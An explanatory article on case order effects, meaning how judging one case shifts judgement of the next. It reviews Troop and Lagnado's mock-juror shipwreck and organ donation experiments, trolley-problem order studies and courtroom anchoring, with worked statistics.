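# Order effects when juries and other evaluators judge similar cases in sequence

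## What does it mean for one case to affect the verdict on the next?

When people judge several cases in a row, an earlier case can change how they judge a later one. In research on moral dilemmas, people's second answer has usually moved toward their first. But *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports the opposite effect in experiments with mock jurors (volunteers acting as jurors), who judged the same killing more harshly if they had first judged a more sympathetic one.

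A case order effect is a change in how a person judges a case depending on whether they have already judged another. The case under study is the target case, and the one judged before it is the context case. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* gives a familiar example from opinion polls, in which people's answers about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore shifted substantially with the order of the two names, although the questions stayed the same.

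An earlier case can shift the next judgement in either direction. In assimilation, the later judgement moves toward the earlier one. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* reviews a finding that singers on the "Idol" television contests tended to get worse evaluations after a weak contestant than after a strong one. In a contrast effect, the later judgement moves away from the earlier one. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Effects of Case Order on Judicial Decision Making*, a summary of a research project on judges, reports that on average a case seems somewhat more serious after a mild one and somewhat less serious after an egregious one. Either effect can make a judgement harsher or kinder, depending on the earlier case. For example, a judge could become more severe through assimilation to an appalling case or through contrast with a sympathetic one.

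Social psychologists have long asked why the same context sometimes pulls a judgment toward it (assimilation) and sometimes pushes it away (contrast). Schwarz and Bless (2007) propose that any evaluation requires a mental picture of the thing being judged and of a standard to compare it with. Information that goes into the picture of the thing itself produces assimilation, while information that goes into the standard produces contrast. A teacher who has just marked a brilliant essay might take it as a sign that the class is good and read the next essay generously, or she might use it as the standard and judge the next essay more harshly.

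Anchoring and position effects are easy to confuse with these. In anchoring, a number or standard met earlier pulls a later estimate toward it, as when a judge's sentence moves toward the one the prosecutor asked for. Anchoring is a common cause of assimilation, but the anchor need not be a case. A position effect is a change that comes from a case's place in the sequence, whatever the earlier cases were. Plonsky, Chen and colleagues found that legal decisions grew more lenient as a sequence went on, that breaks did not reset the drift, and that it was stronger among experienced decision makers. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* notes that contestants who perform first or last tend to get better marks.

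### Order of cases and order of evidence

Most legal research on order is about whether jurors weigh evidence differently depending on when they hear it within a single trial, rather than how one case affects the next. In most of those experiments, late evidence counted for more (a recency effect), though in some, early evidence did (a primacy effect).

Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries drawn from real Polish criminal files to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and readers rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both. The half they read last had more influence on their ratings, and the researchers found no evidence that this effect was weaker among the professionals. Readers who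 also had to rate guilt after the first half gave a more extreme final rating, in the direction of the second half, than readers who rated it only at the end. This matters for case order too, because someone who judges two cases in a row decides the first before seeing the second.

Still, the order of evidence and the order of cases raise different problems. Evidence within a trial all bears on one question, and under probability theory the probability of guilt given two items of evidence should be the same whichever comes first. The facts of one shipwreck, however, are not evidence of what happened in another. A juror with settled values and no duty to follow earlier rulings should, on the face of it, reach the same verdict on each case in either order, though whether the first case might properly teach the juror something about the second is a harder question. Psychologists sometimes speak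 of a "transfer effect" between successive scenarios, which *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* describes as the application to a later scenario of a moral principle activated by an earlier one. The term "case order effect" is more neutral because it doesn't imply a cause.

Case order effects also differ from precedent. A court that follows another court's earlier ruling does so because the law requires it or because litigants need predictability. In a case order effect, evaluators are influenced by their own recent judgements, which no rule requires them to follow.

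An ordinary trial jury hears only one case, which helps explain why researchers have paid more attention to the order of evidence within a trial than to the order of cases. Many other people judge cases in sequence. Members of an American grand jury, who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to bring a case to trial, may consider many cases during their service. Parole boards often take several applications in one sitting. US asylum judges rule on one claim after another, and Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* reports that their previous ruling appears to affect the next. Teachers mark one essay after another, and people who rate the output of AI systems commonly work through a queue.

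### The two-order experiment

The standard way to detect a case order effect is to take two similar cases, A and B, and randomly assign half the participants to judge A and then B, and the other half to judge B and then A. Participants don't see the second case until they have judged the first. This produces four sets of judgements: A first, B first, A second and B second.

The judgements made in first place are the baseline, because those participants have not yet judged the other case. A first-position judgement comes close to what people think of a case on its own. The order effect on A is then a subtraction:

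order effect on A = mean rating of A when second − mean rating of A when first

The subtraction compares people who judged A second with different people who judged it first, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. Determining the direction of the effect requires B's first-position mean as well as the sign of the difference. The effect is assimilation if A's mean moved toward that mean and contrast if it moved away.

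Suppose participants rate how reasonable a defendant's conduct was from 0 to 100, and that case A averages 50 and case B averages 70 when each is judged first. If A averages 60 when it follows B, the order effect is +10, which is called assimilation because A's rating moves toward B's. If A averages 40 after B, the effect is −10, which is called contrast because A's rating moves away from B's. If B averages 70 in either position, A is the labile case, meaning its rating shifts with order, and B is the stable case.

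A position effect can look like contrast or assimilation even when neither case influences the other. Suppose people become 10 points harsher on whatever they judge second, perhaps because they have grown more comfortable criticizing. When A comes second, its score falls from 50 to 40, away from B's, which looks like contrast, and when B comes second, its score falls from 70 to 60, toward A's, which looks like assimilation.

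| Invented pattern | A, first to second | B, first to second | A appears to show | B appears to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each case moves toward the other | 50 to 60 | 70 to 60 | assimilation | assimilation |
| Each case moves away from the other | 50 to 40 | 70 to 80 | contrast | contrast |
| Harsher on anything judged second | 50 to 40 | 70 to 60 | contrast | assimilation |
| Only A shifts | 50 to 40 | 70 to 70 | contrast | no effect |

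When both cases fall by the same amount, the most obvious explanation is a position effect. The bottom row, where A falls by 10 points and B does not change, is harder to interpret. It might mean that B repels A and A has no effect on B. But a general harshening of 5 points combined with a mutual repulsion of 5 points would give the same means, because A would lose 5 points from each effect, while B would lose 5 from the first and gain 5 from the second. Swapping the order of two cases cannot distinguish these explanations.

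Researchers can isolate the effect of earlier cases by having everyone judge the target cases at the same point in the sequence and varying only the cases that come before. Butterfield and Bitter did this in two studies from 2019, which Palo Alto University's *It's all relative* summarises. In the first, 100 people imagined themselves on a grand jury and considered the same three target cases after seeing other cases with either weaker or stronger evidence. Those who had seen weak cases were more likely to send the targets to trial. In the second, 100 people judged parole applications, and the same prisoners seemed more rehabilitated after weak applications than after strong ones. Position in the sequence cannot explain these differences, since both groups judged the targets late. But because nobody judged the targets first, the studies cannot show whether the weak cases raised judgments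 of the targets, the strong cases lowered them, or both.

### Verdicts, ratings and the size of an effect

Experiments of this kind usually collect both a verdict, such as guilty or not guilty, and a rating of the case on a scale, often from 0 to 100. A court needs the verdict, but it is a less sensitive measure for research because it changes only when someone crosses a threshold. A juror who needs 90% certainty to convict will still acquit if her certainty rises from 50% to 70%, but a rise from 89% to 91% would lead her to convict.

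Ratings and verdicts can disagree. In *Law and order effects* (2021), 407 law students read about a murder, with the incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. Late evidence had more influence on their ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty, but the order did not affect how often they convicted. Average ratings can also be ambiguous, since a mean of 50 may come from people who are all undecided or from a group split between 0 and 100. Troop and Lagnado began with a 0–100 scale and later switched to a seven-point scale with a verbal label at each number, partly because they were concerned that people were clustering at the two ends.

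One of Troop and Lagnado's experiments illustrates three statistics that recur in this literature. They asked 199 people in England and Wales to imagine themselves as a judge. A hospital patient wished to end his life on the premises so that his organs could go to others, and the court had to decide whether this was lawful. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version of the case and long-term depression in the other. Participants who judged the multiple sclerosis case first gave it a mean acceptability rating of 57.9 out of 100, while those who judged it after the depression case gave it 43.4. The depression case averaged 32.8 when it came first.

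Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. Here the means differ by about 14.5 points and the standard deviation is roughly 34, so d is 0.43. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.43 would mean that a random participant from the higher group outscored a random participant from the lower one about 62 times in 100.

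An odds ratio similarly measures the effect of order on verdicts. Of those who met the multiple sclerosis case first, 61 granted the application and 37 refused, so the odds of granting were about 1.65. Of those who met it second, 39 granted and 62 refused, so the odds were about 0.63. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.38, where 1 would mean that order made no difference. An odds ratio differs from a ratio of percentages. Here the odds fell by more than half, while the share who granted fell by a little over a third, from 62% to 39%.

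A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. The interval was 5 to 24 points for the drop in ratings and 0.21 to 0.70 for the odds ratio. Neither includes the value that would mean no effect (0 for the drop, 1 for the odds ratio), so chance alone is a poor explanation, though the effect could be modest or large.

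A confidence interval that includes "no effect" is much weaker evidence that there is no effect than people tend to assume. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors’ Note Taking*, 60 mock jurors watched one criminal and one civil trial, and the order of the trials did not predict their verdicts in either. But with about 30 people in each order, the interval around a difference in conviction rates extends about 25 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an order effect of 15 points.

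Troop and Lagnado treat the depression case in their experiment as the stable member of the pair. Its mean rating fell from 32.8 when it came first to 27.2 when it came second, and the interval for that change included zero. The verdicts changed more clearly. When the case came first, 21 of 101 participants granted the application, compared with 9 of 98 when it came second, an odds ratio of 0.39 with an interval from 0.15 to 0.95.

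Both cases, then, scored lower when they came second. Troop and Lagnado interpret the larger drop, in the multiple sclerosis case, as movement toward the depression case, and they may well be right. But the same means would result if whichever case came second was judged about 10 points more harshly, with a pull of 4 or 5 points between the cases. They concede that the two-order design is not ideal for isolating causes, and here it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

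## What happened when mock jurors judged two similar killings in sequence?

The experiments that found harsher judgements after a sympathetic case used two stories about shipwrecked sailors who kill and eat a member of their crew. For the first experiment, Troop and Lagnado recruited about 200 British adults living in England and Wales through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each participant imagined being a juror in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, and judged both stories in random order. The researchers expected order to matter, as it had in research on moral dilemmas, but had no theory about which story's judgements would shift, and the direction of the shift surprised them.

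### The killing of Richard Parker

Both stories are based on a real case. In July 1884 a storm wrecked an English yacht about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope, leaving three men and a boy of 17 in an open boat with two tins of turnips. They caught a small turtle, finished it on the twelfth day and then had nothing to eat. On the twentieth day one of the men, Thomas Dudley, killed the boy, Richard Parker, with the agreement of another, Edwin Stephens. The three survivors ate from the body for four days until a passing ship rescued them.

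Coleridge, the judge who gave the court's decision in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, wrote that on the day before the killing Dudley had proposed drawing lots. The third man, Brooks, refused. Nobody put the idea to Parker, the boy, and they drew no lots. When he was killed, Parker was the weakest of the four and could not resist.

The trial jury returned a special verdict, finding the facts and leaving the court to decide whether the killing was murder. The judges held unanimously that necessity did not excuse it and sentenced both men to death, though the Crown later reduced the sentence to six months in prison. A fair lottery would probably not have saved them. An American court had once suggested that sailors in such a position should choose their victim by ballot, but Coleridge called this a "somewhat strange ground" for a decision.

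### The apprentice and the captain

Troop and Lagnado moved the story to a modern yacht sailing to Australia with a crew of three. A storm sinks the yacht, and the crew escape to a lifeboat with no way to call for help. Their rations run out after two weeks, and they spend a third week with nothing. They have seen no ships and believe they are about 1,000 miles from land. The two versions are the same up to this point.

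In the apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice, whom they expect to die soonest. Once he is asleep, the mate holds him down and the captain kills him with a knife. In the captain case, all three discuss what to do and agree to draw lots. The captain draws the short straw and lets the other two kill him. In both cases, the survivors eat the body, and a ship rescues them six days later.

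The two cases differ in several ways, including whether the crew used a fair procedure, whether the victim consented, and whether he was the most junior or most senior person aboard. The defendants also differ, since the captain and the mate stand trial in one case and the mate and the apprentice in the other. If judging one case changes how people see the other, the experiment cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

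Participants learned that the defendants were relying on "duress of circumstances", a defence for people who break the criminal law because someone faces death or serious harm. The defence requires that the defendants reasonably believed they would otherwise die or suffer serious injury, and that a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing their characteristics, would have acted in the same way. Because the prosecution has to prove its case, participants were to convict only if they were sure that at least one of these conditions was not met. Otherwise they were to acquit.

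These instructions follow the two questions that English judges put to juries, but a real jury trying these sailors for murder could not consider duress as a defence. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), explains that duress is a defence to nearly every crime except murder. The mock jurors were therefore deciding whether the sailors deserved an excuse that English law has refused since *Dudley and Stephens*.

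After each case, participants gave a single verdict covering both defendants, a written explanation, and a rating from 0 to 100 of how reasonable it was for the accused to *argue* duress of circumstances. This is a little different from rating how reasonable it was to kill, since a juror might think a starving sailor fully entitled to raise the defence and still convict him. That difference may explain why the apprentice case got a middling average rating from a group that mostly convicted.

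### The apprentice case after the captain case

The 103 people who judged the apprentice case first gave it a mean rating of 51.5, and 73 of them convicted. The captain case attracted more sympathy. The 99 people who judged it first gave it a mean rating of 69.3, and 37 of them convicted.

The apprentice case's mean rating was 36.2 when it followed the captain case, about 15 points lower than when it came first (95% confidence interval 7 to 24 points). This was a medium effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.51. The drop moved the rating further from the captain case's score, whereas assimilation would have raised it. The captain case's mean rating changed much less, falling 5 points to 64.4 when it followed the apprentice case, and the confidence interval for that drop included zero.

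Both groups read the same two stories, but people who started with the captain case saw a far larger moral difference between the crews. Their ratings of the two cases differed by 33 points. People who started with the apprentice case rated the captain case about 13 points higher.

The verdicts are weaker evidence. Convictions in the apprentice case rose from 71% when it came first to 82% when it came second (p = 0.07). If order had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers conventionally require fewer than 5 in 100, and Troop and Lagnado describe the result as borderline. Convictions in the captain case rose by almost as much, from 37% to 48% (p = 0.16), so the verdicts alone give little reason to single out the apprentice case as the labile one.

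### The second shipwreck experiment

To check whether their surprising result was a fluke, Troop and Lagnado ran another experiment with 300 more people recruited through Prolific, this time predicting the direction of the effect in advance. Of these, 102 judged only the apprentice case, and 98 judged the captain case and then the apprentice case. The remaining 100 read the apprentice case with an added argument from the prosecutor, to test one possible explanation.

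They also changed the questions, so that participants rated how reasonable the accused's actions were, instead of the accused's argument, on a scale from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable). The law was simpler too, because the prosecution accepted that the sailors may have believed their lives were in danger, and jurors had to decide only whether the killing was reasonable. About 9% of participants found this version of the law difficult to understand, compared with 21% in the first experiment.

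People again judged the apprentice case more harshly after the captain case. Its mean rating was 3.05 when they judged it alone, close to "somewhat unreasonable" on the scale. When it came second, its mean rating was 0.74 points lower (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.19). That drop is a little under half a standard deviation, similar in size to the effect in the first experiment.

Of the people who judged the apprentice case alone, 72 convicted and 30 acquitted, a conviction rate of 71%. Of those who had judged the captain case first, 90 convicted and 8 acquitted, a rate of 92%. The odds of acquittal were almost four fifths lower in the second group.

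The conviction rate for people who had seen no other case was 71% in both experiments, so the results can fairly be combined. Together, 145 of 205 people convicted when the apprentice case came first or alone, compared with 171 of 197 (87%) when it followed the captain case. The difference is 16 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 24. The first experiment's weak verdict result therefore seems more likely to reflect a small sample than the absence of an effect.

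One effect size reported for the second experiment cannot be right. The article gives an eta squared (η²) of 0.35 for the drop in ratings, which would mean that seeing the captain case first explained 35% of the variation in people's ratings. But the whole statistical model, which included this factor and the prosecutor's argument, explained only 4% of the variation (R² = 0.04), and one factor cannot explain more than the whole model. Recalculating from the published confidence interval gives about 0.035, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The August 2025 preprint of *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* contains the same figure. The error doesn't affect the means or the verdicts, but anyone who copies the number into a literature review will overstate the effect tenfold.

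Troop and Lagnado present the direction of the effect as a new finding. It appears to be new for paired dilemmas of this kind, but the grand-jury and parole experiments that Palo Alto University summarises had already found contrast effects in legal judgements.

### The organ donation cases

Troop and Lagnado's first experiment was the one on organ donation, whose ratings and rulings appeared earlier as a worked example. Its participants were all between 40 and 65, older than those in the shipwreck experiments.

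The patient has multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. In both, he still wants to die despite treatment, and two other people will soon die without a transplant. Participants learned that suicide is legal in England and Wales but assisting a suicide is not, so the patient and the hospital have jointly asked a court for guidance. English hospitals have made similar requests. In 1993, for example, the courts ruled on whether doctors could lawfully withdraw treatment from a patient named Tony Bland.

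In small tests before the experiment, 82% of the 11 people who read that the man had multiple sclerosis approved, compared with 42% of the 12 who read that he had depression. The experiment confirmed this difference.

The labile case here, multiple sclerosis, was the more sympathetic one, and its rating fell toward that of the depression case, which is assimilation. In the shipwreck experiments, the labile case was the less sympathetic one, so when its rating fell, it moved further from that of the captain case, which is contrast.

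### Which cases moved

The table gives the results of all three experiments. The verdict columns show the percentage of people who decided against the defendants by convicting them, or against the patient by refusing the application. For the apprentice case in the second shipwreck experiment, "first" means that people judged it alone, and the second-position mean is the first-position mean minus the published drop of 0.74.

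| Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Convicted or refused when first | Convicted or refused when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice, first shipwreck experiment (0–100) | 51.5 | 36.2 | 71% | 82% |
| Captain, first shipwreck experiment (0–100) | 69.3 | 64.4 | 37% | 48% |
| Apprentice, second shipwreck experiment (1–7) | 3.05 | 2.31 | 71% | 92% |
| Captain, second shipwreck experiment (1–7) | 3.93 | not tested | 43% | not tested |
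| Multiple sclerosis, organ donation (0–100) | 57.9 | 43.4 | 38% | 61% |
| Depression, organ donation (0–100) | 32.8 | 27.2 | 79% | 91% |

In each of the two experiments that used both orders, people rated the labile case about 15 points lower when it came second and the stable case about 5 points lower. They also gave harsher verdicts on every case they judged second, so the results could reflect a position effect as well as an influence of one case on the other.

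Troop and Lagnado treat the asymmetry as a consistent feature of their results, with judgments shifting for one case in each pair (the labile case) but not for the other (the stable case). The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The drop for the labile case is statistically significant and the drop for the stable case is not, but this doesn't establish that the two drops differ. For example, measured drops of 5 and 15 points could reflect true drops of 12 and 8.

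The article does not report a direct test of the difference, but its confidence intervals allow a rough one. In the first shipwreck experiment, the drops for the two cases differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 11. In the organ donation experiment, they differ by about 9 points, with a margin of about 13. Both ranges include zero, and they would be wider still if, as is very likely, people who are lenient about one case tend to be lenient about the other. It is quite possible that judgments of one case in each pair were much easier to shift than judgments of the other, but neither experiment was large enough to show it.

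Nobody in the second shipwreck experiment judged the captain case second, so it could not show whether judgments of the captain case were stable, although the article counts it among the studies that found an asymmetry. The experiment does confirm the more important half of the finding, that participants judged the apprentice case more harshly after the captain case.

It is also unclear in advance which case in a pair will be labile. The two labile cases had first-position ratings close to the middle of the scale, at 57.9 and 51.5, while the stable ones were further out, at 32.8 and 69.3. People may have fixed views about extreme cases and waver over those in the middle. Troop and Lagnado suggest something similar for the depression case, where people may consider a narrower range of answers reasonable. But two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the captain case was hardly extreme,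 since more than a third of people convicted even when it came first.

### What participants believed about their own judgements

At the end of the first shipwreck experiment, Troop and Lagnado asked participants whether their response to the first case had affected their response to the second. Most (61%) said it had not, and 39% thought it had.

Some of the 61% who denied any influence were probably wrong, but the experiment can't identify them. The 15-point average drop in the apprentice case could come from nearly everyone moving a little or from a minority moving a lot. If only 39% of people had moved, they would have needed to shift by about 40 points on average, which is a lot but possible on a scale where many people choose numbers near the ends. The article also doesn't break the answers down by order, which would show whether people who had just judged the apprentice case second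 were more likely to notice an influence.

About 45% of the people who felt influenced gave the two crews different verdicts, compared with 31% of those who denied any influence (p = 0.09). Troop and Lagnado find this somewhat consistent with people accurately sensing a contrast effect, since contrast drives the two judgements apart. But different verdicts are a poor sign of influence. Most people who judged the apprentice case first convicted, and most who judged the captain case first acquitted, so a juror unaffected by the order could easily convict in the apprentice case and acquit in the captain case.

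Participants also had to choose between two principles. Of these, 12% chose "similar legal cases should be treated the same" and 88% chose "each legal case should be decided on its own merits". The results are hard to square with the second principle, because a case's merits do not change when another case comes before it. But participants could choose only one principle, and many lawyers would endorse both. Two cases with the same merits ought to get the same verdict, and the disagreement is usually about whether their merits are the same.

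Although so few people endorsed treating similar cases alike, 63% gave both crews the same verdict. Given the overall conviction rates, about 46% would have done so if each person's two verdicts had been unrelated. Some of the excess may come from a wish to be consistent, but some surely comes from differences in temperament. A person who thinks killing an innocent shipmate is always murder will convict both crews whichever comes first, and a person who thinks starvation excuses almost anything will acquit both.

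Mock jurors who gave matching verdicts were more likely to endorse treating similar cases the same (16%, compared with 5% of those who gave different verdicts). This is hard to interpret because the question came after the verdicts. Jurors may have followed a principle they already held, or picked the one that best fitted the verdicts they had just given.

Participants' written reasons might have settled some of these questions. If a juror convicted the apprentice's killers because "they could have drawn lots", for example, her reason would be evidence of how the captain case affected her. In the peer-review record of *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, one of the two anonymous reviewers asked whether Troop and Lagnado had analysed these explanations. They replied that they had not, apart from one question in a later experiment.

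### How far the results reach

The evidence for the contrast effect comes from a single pair of cases. The second shipwreck experiment makes it much less likely that chance produced the first result, but it used the same stories, recruitment website and researchers. Recruiting more people would make the estimate for these two stories more precise, but it would not show whether the effect occurs with other pairs of killings. Judgments of the only other pair that Troop and Lagnado tested moved in the opposite direction, so the experiments do not show which direction is more common. Researchers would need to test dozens of pairs to find out, varying the fairness of the procedure, the victim's consent and the victim's rank one at a time.

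Only about 500 of the article's 1,023 participants judged two cases in sequence, and 197 of those judged the apprentice case after the captain case. In two of the five experiments, nobody judged a second case. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* also reports 210 participants in the first shipwreck experiment, but the verdicts add up to 202 and the numbers of men and women to 200. So few missing people could hardly produce a 15-point drop, but they might change a p-value of 0.07 in either direction.

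Participants read short summaries online, usually for 50 to 70 pence, and decided alone. A jury in England and Wales normally has twelve members, who may argue for days. Real jurors also have to work out what happened from conflicting witnesses, whereas the mock jurors were given undisputed facts. This probably made the two shipwrecks easier to compare, since their differences stood out in an otherwise identical story. Two killings in real trials are rarely so similar.

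None of the participants were judges. This matters most for the organ donation cases, which an experienced High Court judge would decide. Troop and Lagnado think such a judge might be less likely to overlook an important consideration on first reading, and so might learn less from an earlier case, but they did not test this. Lay participants are better suited to the shipwreck cases, because ordinary citizens sit on murder juries.

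The other peer reviewer of *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* doubted that results from English-speaking participants and English legal scenarios would apply in other countries. Troop and Lagnado replied that murder and suicide raise similar issues everywhere and that their participants knew few details of English law. This is a fair answer about the law but a weaker one about culture, since attitudes to suicide, seniority and sacrifice vary a good deal between societies. The reviewer also asked what courts should do about the effect, given that they cannot randomize the order in which cases reach them. Troop and Lagnado conceded that they could not offer clear recommendations without a firm explanation of the effect.

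## Do earlier cases usually pull later judgements toward them or push them away?

Experiments have found both effects. When people judge moral dilemmas or choose prison sentences, an earlier case tends to pull the next judgement toward it (assimilation). When mock jurors judge how strong the evidence is in a series of criminal cases, earlier cases have pushed later judgements away (contrast). Nobody has tested a wide enough range of cases to say which is more common overall.

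### The runaway trolley

The best-known evidence for assimilation comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. In the version called Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a later version, called Fat Man, Footbridge or Push, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions save five people and kill one, but people are much more likely to approve of diverting the trolley than of pushing the man.

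People are less willing to approve of diverting the trolley in the Switch case if they have just judged Fat Man, in which a man is pushed into the trolley's path. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reviewed the experiments that had varied the order of the two cases. In one of them, which Lanteri and colleagues published in 2008, 94% of people who judged Switch first found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had already judged Fat Man. Order made almost no difference to judgements of Fat Man, with 48% accepting the push in one order and 46% in the other.

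Petrinovich and O'Neill had found a similar pattern in 1996, using a scale from −5 (strongly disagree with the action) to +5 (strongly agree). Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed two dilemmas in which a doctor could save five patients only by killing a healthy person. Ratings of the two medical dilemmas hardly changed with the order.

In these two results, judging Fat Man first weakened people's approval of Switch but didn't reverse it. Even after Fat Man, 78% of Lanteri's participants accepted diverting the trolley, and an average of 1.5 is still on the approving side of the scale. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* therefore overstates these results in its summary of the research, which says that people tend to approve of Switch when they judge it first and disapprove when they judge it after Fat Man.

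*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a much larger experiment with about 1,400 people who had graduate degrees, roughly a third of them in philosophy. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was either Push, shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, pulling a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

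Each case moved toward the one before it, and Switch moved most. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62) that moved the average from mildly good to just past neutral. Push fell from 5.5 to 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18), and Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3 (d = 0.31).

The ratings moved in opposite directions, so a position effect cannot explain the whole result. If people simply grew harsher on whichever case they judged second, they would have rated Push worse in second place, but they rated it slightly better.

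A position effect could, however, explain why Switch moved so much more than Push. If each case pulls the other toward it by 0.65 points, and people are also 0.35 points harsher on whatever they judge second, Switch would rise by a full point and Push would fall by 0.3, which matches the observed averages. The averages would be the same if there were no position effect and Push influenced Switch more than Switch influenced Push. The asymmetry may therefore come partly from position in the sequence, although researchers usually treat it as a fact about the two dilemmas.

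Order also changed how many people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the corresponding figures were 46% and 70%.

### Order effects among philosophers

Philosophers have followed these experiments closely because they often use intuitions about such cases as evidence for or against moral theories. An intuition is weaker evidence if it depends on which case someone read first. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes one reply, the "expertise defence", which holds that findings about laypeople do not show that trained philosophers' intuitions are equally unreliable.

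The first direct test counted against this defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders, and all three groups showed order effects of similar size. Some scenarios were trolley problems, and others concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. A third set compared harmful actions with harmful omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him your own.

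The 2015 experiment gave philosophers a better chance to resist the order effect. Half the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and a related moral principle, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups was noticeably less susceptible.

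Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were, if anything, more susceptible to order effects than other philosophers. When Switch came first, 26% of the ethicists gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so it is poor evidence that ethicists are more susceptible than their colleagues. But the results don't support the idea that expertise protects people from order effects either.

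The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the options are to save 200 of them for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Most people prefer the certain option when the options are described by how many people will be saved, and the gamble when equivalent options are described by how many will die. Each participant saw one scenario with each wording, and choices in the second scenario shifted toward those that people made under the opposite wording. The shift was about equally large in both directions, so assimilation is not always stronger in one direction.

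It is less clear whether order changes people's principles as well as their judgements of cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 experiment, philosophers' support for this doctrine was 62% after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In 2015, with many more philosophers, the figures were 59% and 62%. The effect on support for the doctrine did not appear again in 2015, although the effect on judgements of Switch did.

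### Which dilemma shifts

Wiegmann and colleagues thought earlier researchers had missed a pattern in the trolley studies. They proposed that a judgement shifts only if people would normally approve of the action and the dilemma immediately before it is one in which they disapprove. They also expected the earlier case to pull the later judgement more strongly when the two cases were similar. Their experiment, which used five versions of the trolley problem that went in small steps from pressing a switch to pushing a man, largely confirmed the pattern.

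*Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* likewise describes the influence as running only from Push to Switch. The larger 2015 experiment suggests that this description is too strict. People rated Drop on the bad side of neutral when they judged it first and less bad when they judged it after Switch, which contradicts the rule. Ratings of Push also shifted a little. Earlier researchers could easily have missed shifts like these. Petrinovich and O'Neill's comparisons involved about 60 or 70 people, and reliably detecting an effect as small as the one on Push requires nearly 1,000.

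Some pairs also shift in both directions. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, which extends the research to dilemmas about objects, calls these symmetric order effects a puzzle that its authors cannot yet explain. A more accurate rule would be that judgements tend to shift less for actions people disapprove of than for actions they approve of.

Troop and Lagnado's organ donation cases fit even the strict version of the rule, since the more acceptable application, from the patient with multiple sclerosis, lost support after the less acceptable one. The shipwreck cases contradict it. Most people convicted the apprentice's killers when they judged the case alone, so under the rule its rating should not have moved, especially not after a more sympathetic case. Instead, its rating moved away from that of the more sympathetic case.

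In one trolley study, Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people five dilemmas, either starting with the action they expected people to find most acceptable or in the reverse order. The Shield dilemma came third in both orders. People rated it lower when a less acceptable dilemma came just before it than when a more acceptable one did (p < 0.01). Since Shield's position never changed, the difference must have come from the earlier dilemmas. This is good evidence of assimilation, but it comes from one dilemma and about 70 people, and the result emerged only when Wiegmann and colleagues reanalysed the original data.

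### Anchoring in the courtroom

In law, most of the evidence for a pull involves numerical judgements. Anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, is among the most reliable findings in psychology. In a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of an unrelated quantity. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, note that many famous psychological effects shrank or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments, but anchoring was two to three times as large as in the original studies.

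This pull also affects judges and prosecutors. In a series of experiments, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave legal professionals a criminal case and a number, then asked them to choose a sentence. The sentences moved toward the number when it came from a prosecutor, from a journalist who telephoned during a break, and even from a throw of dice.

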